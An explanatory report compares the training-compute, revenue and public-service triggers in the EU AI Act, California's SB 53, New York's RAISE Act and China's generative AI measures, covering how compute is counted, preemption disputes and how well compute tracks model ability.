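# Compute, revenue and public-service triggers in frontier AI law, and the gaps between them

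## The triggers and the duties they switch on

Frontier AI laws govern the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that build them. Each law needs a trigger, the fact that makes a legal duty apply to a developer, a model or a service. The European Union's AI Act relies mainly on the amount of computation used to train a model. California and New York set that threshold ten times higher and add a test of the developer's revenue. China's main regulation on generative AI has neither threshold and applies when someone offers a service to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore have heavy duties for a model in one place and none for the same model in another.

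### Training compute

A language model is essentially a long list of numbers, and training adjusts them to improve the model's output. This takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model, as the relevant law counts them. It differs from the speeds that chip makers advertise, which are operations per second.

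A chip running continuously at 10^15 operations a second would take 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years, to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. Ten thousand such chips would reach it in under twelve days, and the American threshold of 10^26 in just under four months.

Training compute is a practical measure for lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. Both the EU and California base some duties on the compute a developer expects to use. The laws differ somewhat in what they count toward the total.

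### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sorts general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, into an ordinary and a stricter class. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. That much compute is typical for a model with one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and a large dataset, so the threshold is low. The figure is only indicative, because a model above it may be too narrow to qualify and one below it may be general enough.

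Article 51 defines the stricter class, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, as those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes such capabilities once cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider, the company that puts the model on the market under its own name, must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold or of learning that it will. In the same notification, the provider can argue that the model lacks such capabilities. The stricter duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold. If the Commission accepts the provider's argument, they end when it informs the provider.

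Under Article 51, the Commission can also designate a model as systemic-risk even if its training compute is below 10^25, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Training compute above 10^25 creates only a presumption that a model belongs in the class, and that presumption can be rebutted.

The duties fall on providers that place a model on the EU market, which means first supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Offering the model through a download, a cloud service or an API (a connection through which other software uses the model) is enough, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts, also count some in-house use, such as using a model that is essential to a service the company sells to others.

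Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A free and open-source release can lift the documentation duties and the need for a representative, but only if the model is not classed as systemic-risk. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement, including fines, began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

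### California and New York

California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* (2025), an overview by the start-up advocacy group Engine. It took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes.

The statute, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A frontier developer is a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above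 $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

California's trigger applies to a developer based on the model it trains, and it can apply before any release. A company that starts a training run it intends to take past 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the start of that run, even if it never sells the resulting model.

The statute addresses "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

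All frontier developers in California must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and respect whistleblower protections. Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which sets out how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. They must also send summaries of the risks from in-house use of their models to the state. The California Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, and the Attorney General enforces the law.

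New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the final version on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Wiley Rein, 2026) traces the compute and revenue thresholds to that amendment, which adopted California's numbers. The act applies from 1 January 2027 to frontier models developed, deployed or operating in New York.

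The California and New York laws still differ in some details. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), New York defines a frontier developer as a person who *has trained* a frontier model, so a company still training its first one is covered in California but not yet in New York. New York is stricter on timing, giving developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and 24 hours if they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement naming their owners, renew it every two years and pay a share of the cost of supervision. Davis Polk notes that California requires no such statement and that New York has no whistleblower protections.

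New York's duties apply to more developers than its penalties do. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) confirms that every frontier developer must report incidents, whatever its revenue. However, the Attorney General can bring civil actions only against large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model therefore has a duty to report but faces little enforcement if it fails to do so.

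### China

Article 2 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) applies the Measures to services that use generative AI to produce text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology but have not offered such a service to the mainland public. Neither training compute nor revenue affects whether the Measures apply, so they cover a small firm that offers a chatbot to the mainland public but not a laboratory with a very large unreleased model.

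Article 22 includes supply through programming interfaces, so a company that leaves the consumer product to someone else is still covered. Under Article 20, the authorities can also order technical measures against a service from abroad that does not meet the rules.

China's Interim Measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, issued them with six other bodies. Providers must use lawfully sourced training data, label generated images and video, act against illegal content and handle complaints. Services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.

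### The four laws side by side

| Law and tier | Trigger | Attaches to | Main duties | Regulator | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose AI model | Wide range of tasks (indicator: more than 10^23 FLOP), placed on the EU market | Model | Documentation, copyright policy, training-content summary | European Commission, through its AI Office | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
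| EU AI Act, systemic-risk model | Capabilities of the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Model | The above, plus evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | European Commission, through its AI Office | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53, frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Developer | Transparency reports, incident reports in 15 days, whistleblower protection | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General | 1 January 2026 |
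| California SB 53, large frontier developer | The above, plus revenue over $500 million with affiliates | Developer | The above, plus a published framework and summaries of in-house risk | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, frontier developer | Has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations; link to New York | Developer | Transparency reports, incident reports in 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
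| New York RAISE Act, large frontier developer | The above, plus revenue over $500 million | Developer | The above, plus a framework, in-house risk summaries, disclosure statement and fees | Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | 1 January 2027 |
| China's Interim Measures | Generative AI offered to the mainland public | Service | Lawful data, labels, action on illegal content, complaints; for some services, security assessment and filing | Cyberspace Administration of China and other departments | 15 August 2023 |

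Two invented companies show how differently the laws can apply. One earns $2 billion a year and sells a model worldwide that was trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. The model is presumed to pose systemic risk under EU law, but if the company has trained nothing larger, it is not a frontier developer in California or New York. The other company earns $50 million a year, has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in California and lets only its own researchers experiment with it. It is already in the lighter tier of frontier developers under SB 53, but the EU and Chinese duties would not apply until it released the model.

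### Exempt, avoiding or in breach

Developers can be free of a duty, or fail to perform it, for different reasons. Many owe nothing because lawmakers chose to leave them out. The European Commission leaves out most companies that fine-tune an existing model, because it treats them as providers in their own right only when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. China's exemption for research and internal use is also deliberate, as is the exclusion of a start-up whose largest model took 10^24 operations to train and which has never planned a bigger one.

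Regulatory arbitrage means arranging lawful activity so that a stricter rule does not apply. A developer might end a training run before it reaches the rule's threshold, or keep a product out of one market. The trigger never occurs, so the developer has not broken the law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warned that some services could withdraw from states where compliance becomes too difficult. Schruers was arguing for a single national rule, and he gave no example of a frontier developer that had left a state.

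A company can breach a duty only after the trigger has occurred. A provider that takes a model past 10^25 FLOP, sells it in the EU and fails to notify the Commission within the two-week deadline has broken the AI Act. A developer that passes the threshold but records a lower figure is also in breach, even if its aim resembles arbitrage. A company practising arbitrage could show the regulator its true figures without revealing a breach.

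A developer is avoiding the rule, rather than merely exempt from it, if it would have acted differently without the rule. Outsiders can seldom tell, because the difference is one of motive. A training run that ends at 9 × 10^25 operations looks the same whether the developer ran out of money or followed a lawyer's advice. A cluster of models just under a threshold would suggest avoidance, but a single model there proves very little. A developer may also find a way to train with less compute for ordinary commercial reasons, and so fall below a threshold that lawmakers set with equally capable models in mind. The trigger then misses a model it was meant to cover, even though no one tried to avoid it.

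### The federal challenge to the state laws

The American triggers depend on two state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, remaining in force. The Trump administration has been trying to have federal law displace them, which American lawyers call preemption. By early December 2026, no federal statute or reported court ruling had displaced either law. Keith, writing on 2 December, still described the states as moving ahead without comprehensive federal legislation. New York was meanwhile preparing to enforce its law. The state's Department of Financial Services opened registration for large frontier developers on 10 November, and the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI unit a week later, as EconoTimes reported.

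The Senate rejected preemption of state AI laws on 1 July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a national standard, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a draft statement that federal rules impliedly preempt some conflicting state laws.

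None of these steps is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) stresses. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor the commission can preempt state law. Its argument about the executive order is strong, since an order to sue a state only starts a lawsuit that a judge must decide. The order also did not stop states from legislating. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump's warning.

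The task force is known to have joined only one suit, which concerned a different kind of law, Colorado's AI Act of 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department intervened two weeks later. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market advocacy group, counts this as the task force's first victory. But according to Broadband Breakfast, Colorado replaced the act with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled. The suit may therefore have helped persuade the legislature, but it set no precedent to use against California or New York.

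Another xAI case poses a more direct legal threat. It challenges California's AB 2013, which requires AI companies to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argues that compulsory disclosure violates its First Amendment right to free speech. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that a district court refused to suspend the law and that California has asked the Ninth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, to uphold that refusal. The appeal was pending in July 2026.

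The outcome depends largely on how strict a test the judges apply. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that the company wants strict scrutiny, which few disclosure laws would survive, while California wants the lenient "rational basis" test. The lower court chose a level in between. A broad ruling for the company could undermine the published frameworks and transparency reports that SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely on. Opponents of the suit think that outcome is unlikely.

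Congress could still settle the matter by statute. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would stop states from creating "new substantive obligations" on developers' risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. The California and New York laws deal largely with these subjects, though the word "new" makes it disputable whether the bill would affect laws already in force. In November Trahan's office described a rewritten version that would set minimum requirements and leave more protective state laws in place. The full text was still unpublished at the end of that month. A Senate draft from September would override state AI laws and let the federal government stop the release of unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

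Keith quotes Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator who opposes broad preemption, as still wanting Washington to deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both deal with catastrophic risk, so this division would shift part of their subject to the federal government. That would not necessarily change the compute trigger, because the FRONTIER Act as introduced covers only developers that train models above 10^26 operations, the threshold that California and New York already use.

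## How training compute is counted in Europe and the United States

The EU, California and New York all count the compute used for a model's main training run, and for any further training by the same developer, toward their thresholds. They differ on much else, such as how they treat the compute used to generate training text with another model. The European Commission has published detailed rules on these points, whereas California and New York each rely on a single sentence, with almost identical wording.

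The EU rules for counting training compute are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### Two ways to estimate the total

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model predicts each token from the ones before it (the forward pass). The training software then calculates how to adjust each parameter to improve the prediction (the backward pass). Nearly all the compute in a training run goes into these two passes. Providers may choose how to estimate this compute, and the Commission describes two methods.

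The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

C = N · L · H · U

- C is the training compute, in FLOP.
- N is the number of chips.
- L is how long they run, in seconds.
- H is the peak theoretical performance of one chip, in FLOP per second.
- U is average utilisation, the share of that peak which the chips actually reach.

The Commission applies this method to an image model whose developer reported 200,000 chip-hours of training, so N · L is 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. With a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip and 50% utilisation, the total is about 10^23 FLOP. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results.

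The Commission assumed 50% utilisation. At 35%, the estimate for the same model would be about 7.6 × 10^22 FLOP, below the EU's indicator for a general-purpose model. A provider can take the true utilisation from its own records, but an outsider usually has to guess.

The architecture-based method starts from the model. For large language models of the common "dense" kind, which use every parameter for every token, the Commission gives an approximation:

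C ≈ 6 · P · D

In the formula 6 × P × D, P is the total number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about four, which gives the 6. D counts a token each time the model trains on it. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 2.6 billion parameters that went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, which makes about 10 trillion training tokens and 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

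Other models are sparse, meaning that each token passes through only some of the parameters. A provider can count compute for these models with a more general rule, which multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each. For example, training a sparse model that uses 50 billion of its one trillion parameters for each token would take about 4.5 × 10^24 operations on 15 trillion tokens. Putting all one trillion parameters into the short formula would give 9 × 10^25, which is twenty times too high and well over the EU threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, examines both methods. It lists complex architectures among the difficulties in counting compute and discusses the need for standard methods.

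The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, so a developer that switches to lower precision may finish training sooner without lowering its compute total.

The two methods can also give different totals when calculations are repeated. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculating them during the backward pass. The Commission lets providers leave out these repeated calculations. The short formula omits them, but a hardware-based estimate may include them because the chips are also in use while they run.

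### What counts toward 10^25

For the systemic-risk threshold, the Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The rule builds on recital 111 of the AI Act, which lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help to interpret the Act's articles. Pre-training is the long training run on a large, broad dataset that gives a model its general abilities, and fine-tuning is further training, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset.

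Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has generated. If the data is not publicly accessible, the provider must count the forward passes that produced it, including those for material it later discarded. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts the forward passes for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten.

The same reasoning probably covers most of the compute used in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training reinforces whatever led to success. The Commission does not discuss these attempts separately, but they are usually private, they exist to improve the model, and the failed ones resemble discarded samples.

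A developer can also build a model from existing ones, by averaging their parameters or by starting a new training run from them. The new model's total then includes the compute used to produce those parameters. The Commission makes no exception for parameters that another company trained.

A narrower count applies to models outside the systemic-risk class, and therefore to the 10^23 indicator. It includes only compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters. Compute used to generate synthetic data can thus count toward the 10^25 threshold but not toward the 10^23 indicator.

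### What providers may leave out

Providers may leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, since they may be unable to tell it from other public data. They may also leave out evaluations and other tests that do not make the model more capable. Research falls outside the count if it improved the model only through what people learned from it. This includes exploratory projects that lead to more efficient training and failed experiments with synthetic data whose results the provider discards.

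A failed experiment can be hard to distinguish from a discarded sample. A developer that generates a million answers and trains on the best tenth counts the compute used to generate all of them, but counts none of it if it finds the answers useless and gives up on the method. The Commission offers no test for the many real projects that will fall somewhere between, for example when a developer abandons one batch, changes the instructions and trains on the next.

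The count also excludes compute used to train auxiliary models. These include reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning, and value functions, which predict how well an attempt will turn out.

The exclusion for distillation can be much larger. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. The provider of the smaller model can exclude all the compute used to train the larger "parent", even though much of the smaller model's ability may come from the parent. The provider must still count the compute for the forward passes in which the parent produced private training data.

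### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The short formula gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 37% below 10^25.

Now suppose that 3 trillion of those tokens are private text generated by a dense model with one trillion parameters. Generating text takes only forward passes, at about two operations per parameter per token, so these tokens take 2 × 10^12 × (3 × 10^12), or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. That raises the total to 1.23 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model is presumed to belong in the AI Act's systemic-risk class.

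If the larger model had generated 6 trillion tokens and the developer had discarded half of them, the total would be 1.83 × 10^25. If the developer had made the 3 trillion tokens publicly accessible, the total would fall back to 6.3 × 10^24, although the model would be the same. A developer can therefore lawfully lower the count by publishing the data, but this also gives the data to competitors.

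These totals all exclude the larger model's own training. If its developer had also trained it on 15 trillion tokens, that would have taken 9 × 10^25 operations, about seven times the smaller model's total of 1.23 × 10^25.

The calculation is harder for a developer that buys text from another company, because the developer may not know the size of the model that generated the text and would have to estimate. When a provider notifies the Commission that a model has passed the threshold, it must describe any approximations it made because it lacked precise information.

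### The 30% margin

A provider must report a figure that, in its best judgement, is within 30% of the true total, measured as a share of the reported figure. A reported figure of 8 × 10^24 therefore allows for a true total from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25. The provider must also document its method, its assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

The margin protects a provider that honestly underestimates its compute. In the example above, with a true total of 1.23 × 10^25, an estimate of 9.5 × 10^24 would be within the margin and below the threshold. The margin does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25. A provider that estimates 1.1 × 10^25 must notify the Commission, even though the true figure could be under the threshold.

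Such a provider would still have to monitor its compute. The Commission expects providers to estimate their training compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is below 10^25, they must track their actual and expected compute from then on so that they can notify the Commission in time.

A provider that believed the higher figure but reported the lower one would have no such protection, because the margin covers only its best judgement. An outsider could hardly tell this from an honest mistake without the provider's records. The Commission's AI Office has started to use its powers to obtain information. It sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

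### One model from pre-training onward

Developers often keep training a model after they release it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run. Any later development by the provider, or by others on its behalf, counts as part of the same model, whether it happens before or after release.

Updates add to a single running total. Suppose a provider releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations and uses another 2.5 × 10^24 to improve it over the following year. The provider must then notify the Commission, because the total has reached 1.05 × 10^25. It cannot restart the count by selling the update under a new name. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission's draft allowed for the possibility that a provider's own modifications would create a new model, but under the final version they never do.

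A provider could challenge the Commission's reading in court by arguing that training after deployment does not count, because Recital 111 refers to activities that enhance a model's capabilities "prior to deployment". However, the activities it lists are only examples of what the total includes, and under other recitals, providers should manage systemic risk over the model's entire lifecycle. The Commission's reading also makes more practical sense, because a model that gains an ability after release is as capable as one that had it from the start.

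A small model that a provider distils from its own large one could count as a further development of the large model and so share its classification. If the small model has had a large pre-training run of its own, it looks more like a separate model with its own compute total. The Commission acknowledges that distillation makes it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, but does not settle how to classify such a model.

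### The shorter American rule

California's counting clause, in the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, covers the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) uses the same wording. Both laws also cover a person who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model, so they include a company still training its first one.

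Neither law includes a formula, an error margin or a list of exclusions. The total "shall include" the kinds of training listed in the clause, so the list may not be complete. But a frontier model is defined as one that "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations, which limits what else a court could add to the count.

The most important open question is whether compute used to generate synthetic data counts. A developer could argue that generating text does not change the parameters of the model in training, so it is not part of a training run. A regulator could reply that compute used only to produce training data is still used to train the model. The developer's argument fits the wording better, since lawmakers listed the kinds of work they wanted to cover and left out data generation. If that argument is right, a developer that uses 7 × 10^25 operations for training and 4 × 10^25 to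 generate private data has not trained a frontier model, although its total by the EU's method would be 1.1 × 10^26.

The American count covers "integer or floating-point operations", while the EU threshold refers only to floating-point operations. This difference has little effect for now because developers still train mostly with floating-point numbers.

New York originally had a rule for distilled models. The version of the bill that the legislature first passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train. A model distilled from such a model also qualified if its own compute cost more than $5 million, with no minimum number of operations. Developers would have calculated these costs from the final training run, using average published prices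 for cloud computing. If a chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second rents for $2 an hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, less than 4% of the 10^26 threshold.

The distillation rule never took effect. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the original article and replaced it with California's wording. A distilled model is now covered only if its own count passes 10^26 operations. The repeal helps developers who argue that the parent's compute is irrelevant, because the legislature removed a rule on distilled models. It is not conclusive, since the legislature replaced the entire article and may have had no particular view on distillation.

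| Compute spent on | EU, toward 10^25 | California and New York, toward 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Later training by the same developer | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, with discarded samples | Not mentioned; probably outside |
| Generating public synthetic data | Left out | Not mentioned; probably outside |
| Training the parameters that a new model reuses | Counts, whoever trained them | Unclear if another developer trained them |
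| Training the parent of a distilled model | Left out | Not mentioned; probably outside |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Evaluations and exploratory research | Left out | Not mentioned |

### Compute that another developer spent

The American clause counts modifications that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model" but does not specify who must have trained that earlier model. Suppose company A trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and publishes it, and company B then trains it further with 3 × 10^25. The finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but neither company alone used 10^26.

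The clause's wording provides a good argument for adding the two amounts together. It includes "the original training run" without requiring that the same developer carried it out, and the words "the developer applies" restrict only the later modifications. On this view, company B's model is a frontier model.

Company B may still not be a frontier developer, because both statutes define the term by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use" to train the model, and company B has used only 3 × 10^25. If it isn't one, it would owe none of the duties, which fall on frontier developers. Company A would owe none either, because its own model took too little compute.

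The narrower reading is more convincing, because counting the original run would leave little meaning in the words "the person has used". It would also turn anyone who fine-tuned a published frontier model into a frontier developer, even a student with a single chip. A regulator could still argue that the original run counts, because the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the counting clause, which includes that run.

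The law firms that have summarised the count do not resolve the question. Davis Polk and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* both explain that the count includes later work on a preceding model, but neither considers a preceding model that another company trained. New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act, so it may be able to clarify this. Until it does, a company in B's position has a strong argument but cannot be sure it would succeed.

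### The EU's one-third rule

A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider in the EU if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original model's training. The European Commission treats that fraction as an indicator of whether the company has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (section 3.2 of its guidelines).

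The Commission chose a fraction because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Training on a billion new tokens takes about ten times as much compute if the model has ten times as many parameters. With a fixed limit, companies that modified large models would become providers after training on far fewer new tokens than companies that modified small ones.

The legal test is still whether the change is significant, so a company just below one third cannot be certain that it is exempt. The European Commission is more definite in its published answers to common questions, where it says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed one third. That would make it difficult for the Commission to pursue a company that had relied on the figure.

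If the original model is in the ordinary class, a modifier that becomes a provider needs to cover only the modification and the new data in its documentation, copyright policy and training summary. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified one is too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the stricter duties. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the original provider's duties may continue alongside the modifier's.

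Because the EU threshold for modifiers is relative to the original model's training compute, its results can look odd beside the American ones. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is one third of that, or about 1.7 × 10^26. A company that modifies the model with 1.6 × 10^26 operations falls below the threshold and does not become a provider in the EU. In California, however, it is a frontier developer even on the narrower reading, because it has used more than 10^26 operations itself. Another company might modify a 3 × 10^25 model with 1.1 × 10^25 operations, about one fifteenth of what the first company used. That is more than a third of the original model's compute, so the second company becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model in the EU, but it is not a frontier developer in California or New York.

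If the modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. A company modifying the 5 × 10^26 model would then reach the threshold with one fiftieth of the compute it would need if the original figure were used. A modifier of a very large model therefore has good reason to obtain that figure or make an estimate it can defend.

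The one-third rule can also leave a model above 10^25 operations with nobody responsible for notifying the Commission. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, and an unrelated company trains it further with 2 × 10^24. The total is now 1.1 × 10^25, but the second company is not a provider by the Commission's indicator because it added less than a third of the original compute. The additional training does not count toward the first company's total either, because that company did not carry it out. The Commission could still argue that the change was significant, or designate the model.

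Section 3.2 does not specify whether a company must add up the compute from successive modifications. Under the same section, the Commission decides case by case who counts as the modifier when a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's API. Control of the model's parameters may be an important factor. If the original provider keeps that control, the fine-tuning may count as its own work, and the compute would then go toward its model's total. The Commission believes that few modifications now pass the one-third mark, but that more may do so as companies use more compute for them.

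## Ability that the compute count does not measure

A compute threshold can identify the most capable models only if more training compute generally produces a more capable model. Lawmakers had good evidence for this when they chose their thresholds. Researchers had found scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the compute used to train a language model and its error in predicting text. In the simplest of these laws, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about the same proportion. Models that predict text better also tend to do better on practical tasks.

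Developers can make models more capable in ways that add little or nothing to the compute count. They can build on existing models, train with better algorithms or let a finished model compute for longer before it answers.

### The case for compute

*Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defended compute thresholds partly on practical grounds. A cloud company can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data. Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimated that the compute for a training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, so either threshold would spare most small companies.

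They also considered compute hard to manipulate. A developer might lower its model's score on a particular test without making the model much less useful. But a developer that keeps the same design and training method cannot cut compute without making the model worse.

Heim and Koessler called compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Compute predicts a model's error, error predicts its ability, and ability predicts risk, but each prediction is rough. Error can fall smoothly while success at a particular task jumps. The harm a capable model causes also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

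### How closely ability follows compute

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used a regression to separate the effects of training compute, release date and developer on the scores of 809 language models in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. Ten times more compute was associated with about 2.2 times the odds of a correct answer, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%.

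Compute mattered most for the highest-scoring models. In the regression, it accounted for 77% of the performance of the best early model, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and 88% of the performance of the best late one, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Training compute grew almost 5,000-fold between the two. Some of these figures rely on outside estimates because data on the largest commercial models is scarce. Compute was still the main driver when the researchers left out the models with the most uncertain estimates.

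Across all 809 models, though, compute explained only about a third of the differences in scores. Efficiency varied widely even within a single company. After allowing for release date, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th. At that ratio, a model trained with 2.4 × 10^24 operations, well below the EU threshold, could match one trained with 10^26. The ratio may be smaller near the thresholds, since Mertens and colleagues suggest that developers can experiment more easily with small models.

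The compute needed for a modest score also fell quickly. In January 2023, a Google model reached 15% on the exam, after correction for guessing, with about 1.3 × 10^23 operations. A later Nvidia model scored slightly higher with 2.5 × 10^21, a fiftyfold reduction. When the researchers included models from small developers, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold. Google's model was just above the EU's 10^23 indicator for a general-purpose model, while Nvidia's was far below it.

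### Building on existing models

Fine-tuning usually takes around 1% as much compute as pre-training, according to Heim and Koessler. Yet they cite estimates that fine-tuning and other improvements made after pre-training can raise ability as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20 would. The EU, California and New York all count the compute used for fine-tuning, but they don't adjust for its larger effect. Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning compute out of the count, because scaling laws describe pre-training and because developers fine-tune the same model many times.

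Distillation can transfer much of a large model's ability to a small one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (January 2025) that distillation and similar forms of reuse could cut the compute needed for a model to as little as about a tenth. They recommended that the United States and the EU allow for this saving when applying their thresholds. They also estimated that model expansion, which means enlarging an existing model and training it further, could save 20% to 76%. They acknowledged that their figures came from experiments not designed to measure such savings.

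Mertens and colleagues provide more recent evidence, but they do not isolate the effect of distillation. Their category of developer "secret sauce" combines distillation (learning from larger models) with better data, fine-tuning and engineering skill. They estimate that these together made Microsoft about 60 times as efficient as small developers, and the Chinese company DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficient. They calculated compute from each model's own parameters and training tokens, so the total excludes the compute used to train any larger model it learned from. Distillation could account for much of Microsoft's advantage or very little, so the tenfold estimate from 2025 remains uncertain.

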